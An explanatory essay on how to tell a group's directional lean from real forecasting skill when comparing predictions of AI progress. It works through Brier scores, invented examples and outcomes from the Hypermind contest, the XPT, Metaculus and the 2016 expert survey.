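# Telling directional bias from forecasting skill when one group does better at predicting AI

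## Why a group that expects fast progress wins when progress is fast

A forecast of AI progress is a numerical prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, how much money will go into them or what effects they will have. Some forecasts come from public platforms where anyone can enter a probability. Others come from surveys, or from tournaments in which an organiser asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers once the dates have passed. Because everyone answers the same questions, the organiser can compare groups as well as individuals.

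These comparisons often involve two kinds of forecaster. Organisers recruit domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions concerned politics and economics. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people of both kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, the domain experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters.

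The experts may have understood AI better, but such a gap alone cannot prove it, because a group can score better for any of four reasons.

Directional bias, discrimination, calibration and chance can all affect which group scores better. Directional bias, or lean, is a tendency across questions to forecast faster or slower progress than occurs, or than another group forecasts. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, whatever the average level of the forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Critics sometimes dismiss forecasting tournaments as contests that reward the lucky. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) discusses this complaint before defending well-designed tournaments, and the complaint has force when there are few questions.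 If ten events behave like ten tosses of a fair coin, eight or more will fall on the same side about one time in nine.

A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who gives every event an 80% chance, in a period when 80% of the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Giving 55% to every event that happens and 45% to every event that doesn't shows perfect discrimination but poor calibration. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored each participant separately on calibration and discrimination in a study of expert predictions that ran for almost 20 years. Most headline comparisons of AI forecasters report only a single number.

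### The scores

That number is usually a Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. For *n* yes-or-no questions, with *p* the probability a forecaster gave and *y* the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the event not happening, so his published scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as scores on the scale used here.

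The Brier score is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the whole family of such rules. The logarithmic score, which the forecasting platform Metaculus uses, is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it can penalize a confident miss far more than the Brier score does. For quantities such as a test result or a sum of money, forecasters often give percentiles. A 90th percentile of 60 means that the forecaster sees a 90% chance that the value will be 60 or lower.

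A proper scoring rule removes the incentive for forecasters to misstate their beliefs. But it doesn't separate directional bias from the ability to tell which events will happen, because a group that sincerely expects fast progress everywhere and a group that sincerely expects slow progress everywhere are both reporting what they believe.

### Why the questions must point the same way

The questions need a common direction before anyone can see a lean. In an invented example, a forecaster who expects fast progress might give 70% to "Will an AI system score above 80% on benchmark A by the end of next year?" and 30% to "Will the best score on benchmark B still be below 80% at the end of next year?" (A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems.) The average is 50%, so it doesn't show the lean. If the analyst rewords the second question so that "yes" means the score has reached 80%, the same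 belief becomes 70% on both questions and the lean is visible. An oriented question is one coded so that "yes" or a higher value always means faster progress.

Mixed wording can hide a lean, but it can also make a lean look like discrimination. Suppose half of a list of 100 questions ask whether something fast will happen, half ask whether it will fail to happen, and progress turns out fast on 80% of the questions in each half. A forecaster who always gives 70% to the faster outcome will have given, on average, 62% to the events that occurred and 38% to the events that did not. That gap of 24 percentage points looks like an ability to tell which events will occur. Once the analyst orients the questions so that "yes" always means the faster outcome, every forecast is 70% and the gap is zero. The Brier score is 0.17 under either wording.

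In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) analysed a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the United States intelligence community, with questions on topics ranging from elections to the euro crisis and infectious disease. The choice of which answer to label "alternative A" is arbitrary for such questions, but it changes the measured calibration and discrimination without changing the Brier score. Merkle and Hartman therefore shuffled the labels many times and averaged the results. This is reasonable when the questions share no natural direction, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of directional bias. With yes-or-no questions, shuffling pulls both the average forecast and the average outcome towards 50%, so a consistent tilt towards fast progress disappears from the averages.

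Most AI questions have a direction, and it is routine to code them so that higher numbers mean faster progress. In an analysis of Metaculus forecasts published by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, the analyst reversed the coding of questions on which lower numbers meant faster progress. One such measure was perplexity, which falls as a language model gets better at predicting text.

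For some questions, it is unclear which outcome would indicate faster progress. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey for 2025 that asked what share of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem. That share could rise because of faster progress, a few bad news stories, or less attention to other problems. It is safest to decide which direction each question points, or to set it aside as having none, before looking at the outcomes.

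### Two groups that cannot tell one question from another

Suppose two groups forecast the same list of oriented questions. Group F expects fast progress and gives 70% to every "faster" event on the list. Group S expects slow progress and gives each of those events 30%. Neither group has any discrimination, because each gives the same probability to every event.

Suppose the world turns out fast and 80% of the events happen. Group F pays 0.09 on the events that happened and 0.49 on those that did not:

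$$F:\quad 0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.2 \times 0.49 = 0.17$$

$$S:\quad 0.8 \times 0.49 + 0.2 \times 0.09 = 0.41$$

Group F wins by a wide margin and also beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. An observer who saw only this result might well conclude that F's members know something about AI that S's members do not. If the world instead turns out slow and only 20% of the events happen, the scores swap exactly, with 0.41 for F and 0.17 for S. Averaged over the two worlds, each group scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

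Each event that happens puts F ahead by 0.40 on that question, and each event that doesn't happen puts S ahead by the same amount. So F wins if more than half of the events occur, and S wins if fewer than half do. With an odd number of questions, there is always a winner. The logarithmic score has the same problem. Using natural logarithms, F gets 0.53 and S gets 1.03 in the fast world, and these scores swap in the slow world. Each group's average across the two worlds is 0.78, which is again worse than the 0.69 from always forecasting 50%.

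The same numbers show why good calibration in one period is weak evidence of skill. In the fast world, F said 70% and 80% of the events happened, so F was only 10 points off, and slightly too slow. In the slow world, the same people with the same beliefs are 50 points too fast. F is 40 points from group S in both worlds, so it helps to say whether a lean is relative to outcomes or to another group.

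A third group shows what discrimination adds. Suppose the list has ten questions, ordered from the easiest achievement to the hardest. In the fast world the eight easiest happen, and in the slow world only the two easiest do. Group D doesn't know which world is coming, but it can identify the easiest and hardest events. It gives 90% to the two easiest, 10% to the two hardest and 50% to the six between. Its average forecast is 50%, so it has no lean relative to the midpoint. It scores 0.154 in both worlds.

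| Forecasts | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group F: 70% on everything | 0.170 | 0.410 | 0.290 |
| Group S: 30% on everything | 0.410 | 0.170 | 0.290 |
| Constant 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Group D: sorts the extremes, no lean | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Group D's sorting with 70% on the middle six | 0.058 | 0.298 | 0.178 |

In the fast world, F trails D by less than 0.02. A single period of fast progress would therefore make a group with no discrimination look nearly as good as a group with a fair amount of it, and only the slow world would clearly distinguish them. The bottom row is probably closer to real forecasters, who have both some discrimination and some lean. This mixture gets by far the best score in the fast world. Its advantage over F comes entirely from discrimination, and its advantage over D entirely from the lean. The total score of 0.058 doesn't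 separate the two, so an analyst has to go back to the individual forecasts to do so.

The averages in the table assume that the two worlds are equally likely. If the probability of the fast world were instead above two in three, group F could expect to beat the constant 50% forecast. If it were five in six, the best constant forecast for every question would be 70%.

### What a lean is worth when the direction changes

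People compare forecasters on settled questions largely to decide whom to believe about unsettled ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats knowledge of which types of forecaster best predict AI progress as a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. The source of a good score matters a great deal for this purpose, because discrimination helps whether progress is fast or slow, while a lean toward fast progress helps only when progress is fast. If progress slows, group F's advantage turns into a deficit of the same size.

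Group D's sorting also helps an official who must choose which of five possible AI capabilities to prepare for first. A group that gives 70% to all five is no help with that choice. A lean is also easy to copy. Group S could match group F by adding 40 points to each of its own forecasts, but no group could acquire group D's sorting by adding a constant.

It was harder to win through directional bias alone in the earlier tournaments where superforecasters made their name. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute their team's victories in the IARPA tournament to finding ways, faster than their competitors, to move probabilities towards 1 for things that happened and towards 0 for things that did not. The questions ranged from elections to epidemics, so forecasters could not favour one direction throughout, except perhaps by expecting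 nothing to happen. In a set of AI questions, nearly all the answers can depend on how fast AI progresses.

Even when progress is fast, expecting it helps a group only if outcomes land closer to the fast forecasts than to the slow ones. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, which had 421 respondents, those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they were about as accurate as respondents with later dates, who did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Progress in 2025 was not slow, but the median respondent had already expected a great deal of it. The median forecast was too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair (88%, against a best result of 80.9%), and too low on Cybench, a test of computer security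 skills (62%, against 82%). Expecting faster progress therefore tended to reduce accuracy on the first and improve it on the second. The XPT had a comparable case outside AI, in which domain experts expected cheaper green hydrogen than superforecasters did, and the price stayed above both forecasts.

Brier had already noticed that his score rewards a correct lean. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who always said 20%, the supposed normal rate for the climate, would score 0.44 on Brier's doubled scale. One who foresaw a wetter spell and always said 30% would score 0.42, even if they couldn't tell one occasion from another. The actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored 0.19. Foreseeing the wetter spell improved the score only slightly because the improvement grows with the square of the departure from normal, which was small. In the two-world example,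 moving from 30% on everything to the true rate of 80% would improve the score by 0.25, more than the gap between the scores of group F and group S.

Brier thought that a forecaster with some skill at foreseeing such a departure should use it. A group that expected fast AI progress for good reasons could say that it had done so. On this view, the group's expectation was knowledge, and perhaps the most important knowledge anyone could have had about the period.

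## How the AI forecasts of 2021 and 2022 turned out

Few forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected AI to progress as fast as it did. Most of the evidence comes from two contests. In August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind began predicting scores on four AI benchmarks. From June to October 2022, participants in the XPT answered questions about AI and several other subjects. Both groups made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the middle of 2025, enough outcomes were known to compare with the forecasts.

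### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the first contest. Forecasters on Hypermind typically earn money under a proper scoring rule. Each benchmark question had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years with larger payouts for later years. Participants forecast the best score any AI system would have achieved by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check how far off their central forecasts were and whether they had allowed for the actual result.

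MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, without multiple-choice options. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness, meaning how well a system recognises images that researchers have altered to fool it.

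| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The results on MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The other two results were also some way from the centre, but the forecasters had given outcomes like them a reasonable chance.

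The forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they expected it to pass 50% only by June 2025. Even that forecast surprised Steinhardt, who thought it implied very fast progress. Google's language model Minerva reached 50.3% three years early.

Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, apparently by coincidence. The previous best score on MATH was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, that would have been the official result, and anyone counting errors by direction would have recorded the forecast of 12.7% as a small overestimate instead of a huge underestimate, even though the forecasters would have understood AI no better.

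Hypermind's software may have contributed to the misses, because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own forecasts for the contest, thought there was a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. But he was 90% confident that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, which they made with software that had no such limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of what they expected for 2026.

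Machine-learning researchers probably expected even less. Steinhardt thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were aggressive, and he believed he was more optimistic about progress than the median researcher. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing models. But these researchers didn't register any forecasts, so nobody can score them. According to *Language models surprised us*, which draws on the forecasting contests of both years, progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people.

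Adversarial CIFAR-10 is the most informative of the four benchmarks for telling directional bias from discrimination. A forecaster who expected slightly faster progress than the Hypermind crowd on every benchmark would have done better than the crowd on the other three and worse on this one. To beat the crowd on all four, a forecaster had to expect capabilities to improve faster than the crowd predicted and robustness to improve more slowly. Anyone who predicted this in advance would have shown some discrimination, although a single exception is too little evidence to rule out a lucky guess.

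### The forecasts for June 2023

On 17 July 2022, after seeing the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023. He later compared them with the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day and with a new set of Hypermind forecasts, which closed on 14 August 2022.

The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. He had therefore expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd expected a little more progress than he did, and he judged that the crowd did slightly better overall because his error on MMLU was larger than his error on MATH.

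The Hypermind forecasters had an extra month of information and could read Steinhardt's published forecasts, but the MMLU result was far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned in July 2022 that their median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. The Hypermind forecasters did better on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than his and still included the result.

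These results also depended on what the rules allowed. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the source of the 69.6% score on MATH, also reported a method that scored about ten percentage points higher, but it didn't count because its training had used data that the rules excluded. That score would probably have turned Steinhardt's slight overestimate into an underestimate. Soon after the closing date, another team reported 84.3% using a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code, but the question didn't allow calculators.

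The XPT had asked about scores in 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not yet check its participants' forecasts against results. He used the August 2023 Metaculus forecast for 2024 to estimate how likely the 2024 score was to exceed each group's 95th percentile. When it makes its forecast, a well-calibrated group should expect this to happen 5% of the time.

| Group | Chance that MATH exceeds its 95th percentile | Chance that MMLU exceeds its 95th percentile |
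|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | about 25% | about 50% |
| XPT AI experts | about 15% | about 30% |

Steinhardt's own figure for MATH was 7%. His median forecast was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% against 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributed the difference to practice at calibration, since inexperienced forecasters tend to underestimate how wide a 95% range should be. Forecasts with the same median can therefore differ a good deal in how well they account for surprises.

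Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking covers only two benchmarks, and he was judging his own forecasts along with the others. Metaculus was both a competitor in the ranking and, a year later, his standard for judging the XPT groups. The larger problem is that the top four places follow the order of how much progress each expected, so a ranking by skill would have looked much like a ranking by directional bias. Metaculus expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt, he expected about as much as the experts, and the superforecasters expected less.

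The experts did well, which reversed Steinhardt's impression from the year before that experts had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. He suggested that experts who choose to register a forecast may be more likely than their colleagues to be right. People may also think harder about a formal forecast with money attached than about a casual remark. If so, experts' accuracy in a tournament is a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed.

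### How the XPT collected its forecasts

The XPT had almost equal numbers of superforecasters and experts. The experts came from several fields, because the tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically submitted their first forecasts in July 2022 and their last in October, and the tournament closed on 31 October.

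Because participants read and debated one another's arguments, the final forecasts of the two groups are not independent. On the XPT question about the cost of the largest AI training experiments, the experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. One argument for low figures was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. On this question, discussion made the experts' lean toward higher figures, relative to the superforecasters, smaller in the final forecasts than in the initial ones.

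Forecasters also shared news during discussion. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was only 55%, barely above the score that Minerva had just achieved. Google had published that score around the time the first forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suspected that some experts did better because they already knew about it. At a later stage, at least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress. Experts have an advantage when they keep up with new results, but it shrinks as soon as others hear the news. Knowing today's best score also doesn't necessarily make an expert better at judging which scores will rise fastest.

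Participants did not all answer the same questions. One person who took part in both contests later said they had skipped the XPT's question on MMLU, among others, because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. The number of respondents could also be small. Only five AI experts, compared with 27 to 32 superforecasters, answered a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by a given date. In a group of five, one or two unusual people can shift the result considerably, though the benchmark questions may have attracted more people.

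### What the two groups expected of AI

The clearest results concern three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The third benchmark, QuALITY, tests understanding of long passages of text. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year an AI system would win a gold medal, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The second and third columns below show the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column is a calculation explained later.

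| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters with their odds multiplied by 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 46% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 21% |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 26% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 7% |

These probabilities depend on how wide a range of scores counts as each benchmark result. A group could give 43.5% to one result and 21.4% to another just because the first range was wider. Comparing the two groups on the same question is safer, because the same range applies to both.

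Both groups underestimated progress on all four measures. The experts gave Olympiad gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Scoring this as a yes-or-no question gives the experts a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. The experts did better, but both groups did far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

The Hypermind forecasts were also too low. This makes the shared underestimate more credible, though the two contests overlap because both used MATH and MMLU. In the survey for 2025 discussed above, however, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was mostly close to the result on five benchmarks related to AI research and development, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Those respondents had seen several years of fast progress that forecasters in 2022 had not.

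On all four measures, the experts also gave the actual result a higher probability than the superforecasters did. This is good evidence that the experts expected faster progress. It is much weaker evidence of discrimination, because all four results were faster than the groups had anticipated, so none of these questions could have revealed a tendency by the experts to expect too much. To show discrimination, the experts would also have needed to give low probabilities to some fast developments that did not happen.

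The last column of the table shows that little discrimination is needed to explain the gap. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 on every question brings their probabilities within five percentage points of the experts'. This works like adding 40 points to each of group S's forecasts in the invented example, except that multiplying the odds can't push a probability above 100%. The adjustment uses no information about which benchmark would rise fastest.

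The number 3.4 comes from the four gaps themselves, so the close match doesn't prove that the groups differed only in their lean. Experts who understood language models well could have produced the same four figures. They might, for example, have seen before others did that larger models would do better on nearly every test of language and reasoning. Their forecasts of faster progress would then have reflected knowledge, but the four results would look the same if the experts had a general habit of expecting a lot from AI.

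### The other settled questions

These four measures are a small part of the 38 XPT questions that had settled by mid-2025 and were scored by the Forecasting Research Institute. Those questions also covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Across all 38, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant.

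The scoring was sensitive enough to detect a large difference, since a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Combining forecasts also mattered more than choosing between the two kinds of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants were.

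Still, the fact that the groups did about equally well across these 38 questions doesn't show that they were equally good at everything. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why simple mechanical forecasts did well. When nearly everyone correctly expects nothing unusual to happen, a question gives little evidence about which group forecasts better. Each group could also have done better in different fields. If the experts did better on AI but the groups did about equally well overall, the experts probably did somewhat worse on the remaining questions.

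Accuracy on these questions was also no guide to whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks. The XPT therefore offers little evidence on whether people worried about AI are better forecasters than people who aren't. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts only for distant dates, so their views on the distant future don't reliably indicate how they leaned on the questions that have been resolved.

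### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. For green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed directly from the air by machines, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million. These were 32 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million.

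If cheaper hydrogen and more captured carbon count as faster progress, the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on both questions, as they had on the four AI measures. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was faster than both groups expected, and less accurate on these climate questions, where it was slower. A consistent tendency to predict faster technological progress than the superforecasters would produce this pattern. Relative to the outcomes, neither group erred in a consistent direction, since both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

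The experts in the two sets of results were mostly different people, so the results don't show that experts are technological optimists in general. The domain experts were AI specialists on the AI questions and climate or energy specialists on the hydrogen questions, and only someone with expertise in both fields would appear in both sets. The superforecasters, as generalists, could answer questions in either field, although the group figures don't show how many of them answered both.

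The pattern has at least three possible explanations. Experts of all kinds may expect new technology to arrive quickly. Or they may be optimistic mainly about their own field, perhaps because they chose it for its promise and work with others who did the same. It may also be that the AI specialists understood AI better, and the climate specialists misjudged two difficult technologies. If experts are optimistic about technology in general, the AI specialists should also have expected cheaper hydrogen than the superforecasters did. If experts are optimistic only about their own field, the AI specialists' hydrogen forecasts should be similar to the superforecasters'.

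The question about Bostrom and AGI allows a rough version of this test, because the published forecasts include figures for experts from all fields combined and for the AI specialists alone.

| Group | AGI affirmed by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts from all fields | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% |
| AI experts only | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% |

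For 2030, the experts as a whole were closer to the superforecasters than to the AI specialists, as one would expect if people are optimistic mainly about their own field. For 2050 and 2100, they were much closer to the AI specialists, which fits a more general optimism. Only 12 to 15 experts answered, five of them AI specialists, so neither comparison can show which explanation is right. A better test would compare each AI specialist's forecasts outside AI, on hydrogen and carbon capture, with those of the superforecasters who answered the same questions.

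## Measuring a group's lean directly

Comparing AI specialists' and superforecasters' predictions about hydrogen or carbon capture would show whether one group leans relative to the other. An analyst can measure a group's lean relative to outcomes without a second group, by applying signed errors, outcome percentiles or a shift test to the group's own forecasts once the questions have resolved.

### Three measures

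The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, averaged over oriented questions. With *f* the forecast and *y* the outcome:

$$\text{signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)$$

A positive signed error means the group expected faster progress than occurred, and a negative one means it expected slower progress. The Brier score squares each error, so it loses the sign. On yes-or-no questions, the signed error is the average probability minus the share of events that happened. In the invented fast world, where 80% of the events happened, group F's signed error was −10 percentage points, and group D's was −30, because its forecasts averaged 50%. D still had the better Brier score, which shows that a group can lean further from the outcomes than another group and forecast more accurately.

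Signed errors are hard to average when they are in different units, such as benchmark points and dollars of revenue. For money, it is usually better to use the ratio of forecast to outcome. Signed errors also don't reflect how sure people were, and a ten-point miss means more from someone who gave a five-point range than from someone who gave a forty-point range.

Percentiles take that uncertainty into account. If a forecaster's 75th percentile for a benchmark score is 60 and the 90th is 70, an actual score of 65 falls at about the 82nd percentile of the forecast. If a group's forecasts are calibrated, the outcomes over many questions should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the group underestimates progress, the outcomes cluster near 100. Outcomes clustered at both ends suggest that the group's distributions are too narrow, which is a different fault from a lean.

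Here is an invented group that has forecast eight benchmark scores and eight figures for spending on computers:

| Where the outcome fell in the forecast | Benchmarks | Spending | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Second quarter | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third quarter | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Highest quarter | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The group expected too little of benchmarks and too much of spending. These two leans cancel when the analyst pools the questions, so the last column is exactly what a calibrated group would produce on average. With only eight questions, a calibrated group would see seven or more outcomes in the upper half about one time in 28, even if the questions were independent.

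The shift test applies one rule to move every forecast in the same direction, then scores the forecasts again. If people forecast dates, the analyst can multiply every waiting time by 1.5. If they gave probabilities, the analyst can add a constant or multiply the odds, as with the factor of 3.4 applied to the XPT superforecasters. In the fast world, adding 50 points to each of group S's forecasts improves its Brier score from 0.41 to 0.16, while adding 10 points to each of group F's improves its score from 0.17 to 0.16. The size of the best shift measures the lean. Both groups have the same score after their best shifts because neither could distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

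The shift test keeps the questions in the same order, so it helps separate lean from discrimination. But the analyst chooses the best shift after seeing the outcomes, and with a short list of questions, some small shift will nearly always improve the score, even for a group with no lean.

### Several leans in one tournament

The analysis of Metaculus forecasts published by Open Philanthropy is a real example of leans that cancel out. Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. For each one, the analyst found the percentile at which the outcome fell in the platform's combined forecast when the question closed.

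The percentiles were spread evenly and showed no bias when pooled, but separating them by category revealed biases. Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research publications. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain that error.

These results may mean that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while attention and money lagged behind, but the analyst saw problems with that reading. The computing questions were mostly about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mainly run numerical simulations, and some machines near the top had none of the graphics processors used to train AI. Six-month counts of new papers may depend more on conference dates than on the field's growth. Someone whose forecasts were too high on these questions may therefore not have been mistaken about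 AI.

The errors also differed in their distribution. When a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. So the overestimates reflected overconfidence as well as a lean.

A group's overall score does not show which way its forecasts lean. When Metaculus scored its 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, its weighted forecast got a Brier score of 0.182, comfortably better than a constant 50% forecast. The direction of the lean may also have changed over time. In 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 settled AI questions on the platform and found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasts leaned toward *faster* progress than occurred.

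### The 2016 survey with its dates moved

The shift test has been tried on an older set of forecasts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a top-forty song. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

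Levermore (2023) judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the median forecasts. By that simple count, the experts showed almost no lean. He then scored the forecasts as given and with all the waiting times lengthened or shortened. The last column below repeats the calculation from the dates and judgements in his table, using his rule of rounding each forecast down to the nearest stated probability, with a minimum of 10%.

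| Waiting times | Brier score Levermore gives | Recalculated from his table |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| As forecast | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Shifting the experts' dates worsens the score less in the recalculation, but their actual dates still score best in both columns. This is evidence against a large lean in either direction. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because the differences depend on a handful of judgements. Levermore first scored the experts at 0.19, then changed this to 0.21 after reconsidering two milestones. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a reader argued that AI could already write a high-school history essay worth high marks. Levermore disagreed at the time, but later thought that GPT-4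 could do it. Counting that milestone as achieved changes the recalculated scores to 0.27 for longer waits, 0.24 for the actual dates and 0.25 for shorter waits, so expecting faster progress worsens the score by only 0.01.

Readers also disagreed about how good a score of 0.21 is. One pointed out that answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, which would make the shifted forecasts about as good as knowing nothing. Levermore replied that choosing at random among the survey's three probabilities would score 0.36, so even the shifted forecasts were much better than guessing. Both figures are right, but a more useful comparison for separating lean from discrimination is a forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32). That forecaster would have scored 0.216, about as well as the experts, while knowing roughly how fast AI will move but nothing about which tasks will come first.

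Levermore tested whether the experts knew which areas would advance fastest by shuffling their forecasts among the tasks. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts did know. But he shuffled only once, and that shuffle happened to score worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts. Roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did. The rounding puts the experts at a disadvantage, because it turns a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten into a flat 10%. Even allowing for this, there is little evidence that they could tell which areas would advance faster.

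Here too the small overall lean combines larger, opposite leans in different areas. Levermore thought that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The experts had given AI a lower chance of writing good Python code by 2023 than of folding laundry as well as a person.

The wording of the survey's questions also affected the apparent lean. When asked when AI would have an even chance of creating a top-forty song, respondents gave a median of 10 years, but when asked for the chance that it would do so within 10 years, they gave a median of 27.5%. The same people can therefore seem to have predicted faster or slower progress than actually occurred, depending on which answer the analyst scores. In Levermore's sample of ten tasks, the wording mattered for seven, and usually but not always the first kind of question produced the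 earlier forecasts.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, many people who followed AI closely had high expectations for it, and respondents to the AI Digest's survey, recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, had extremely high ones. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. This made them especially likely to overestimate a year of progress.

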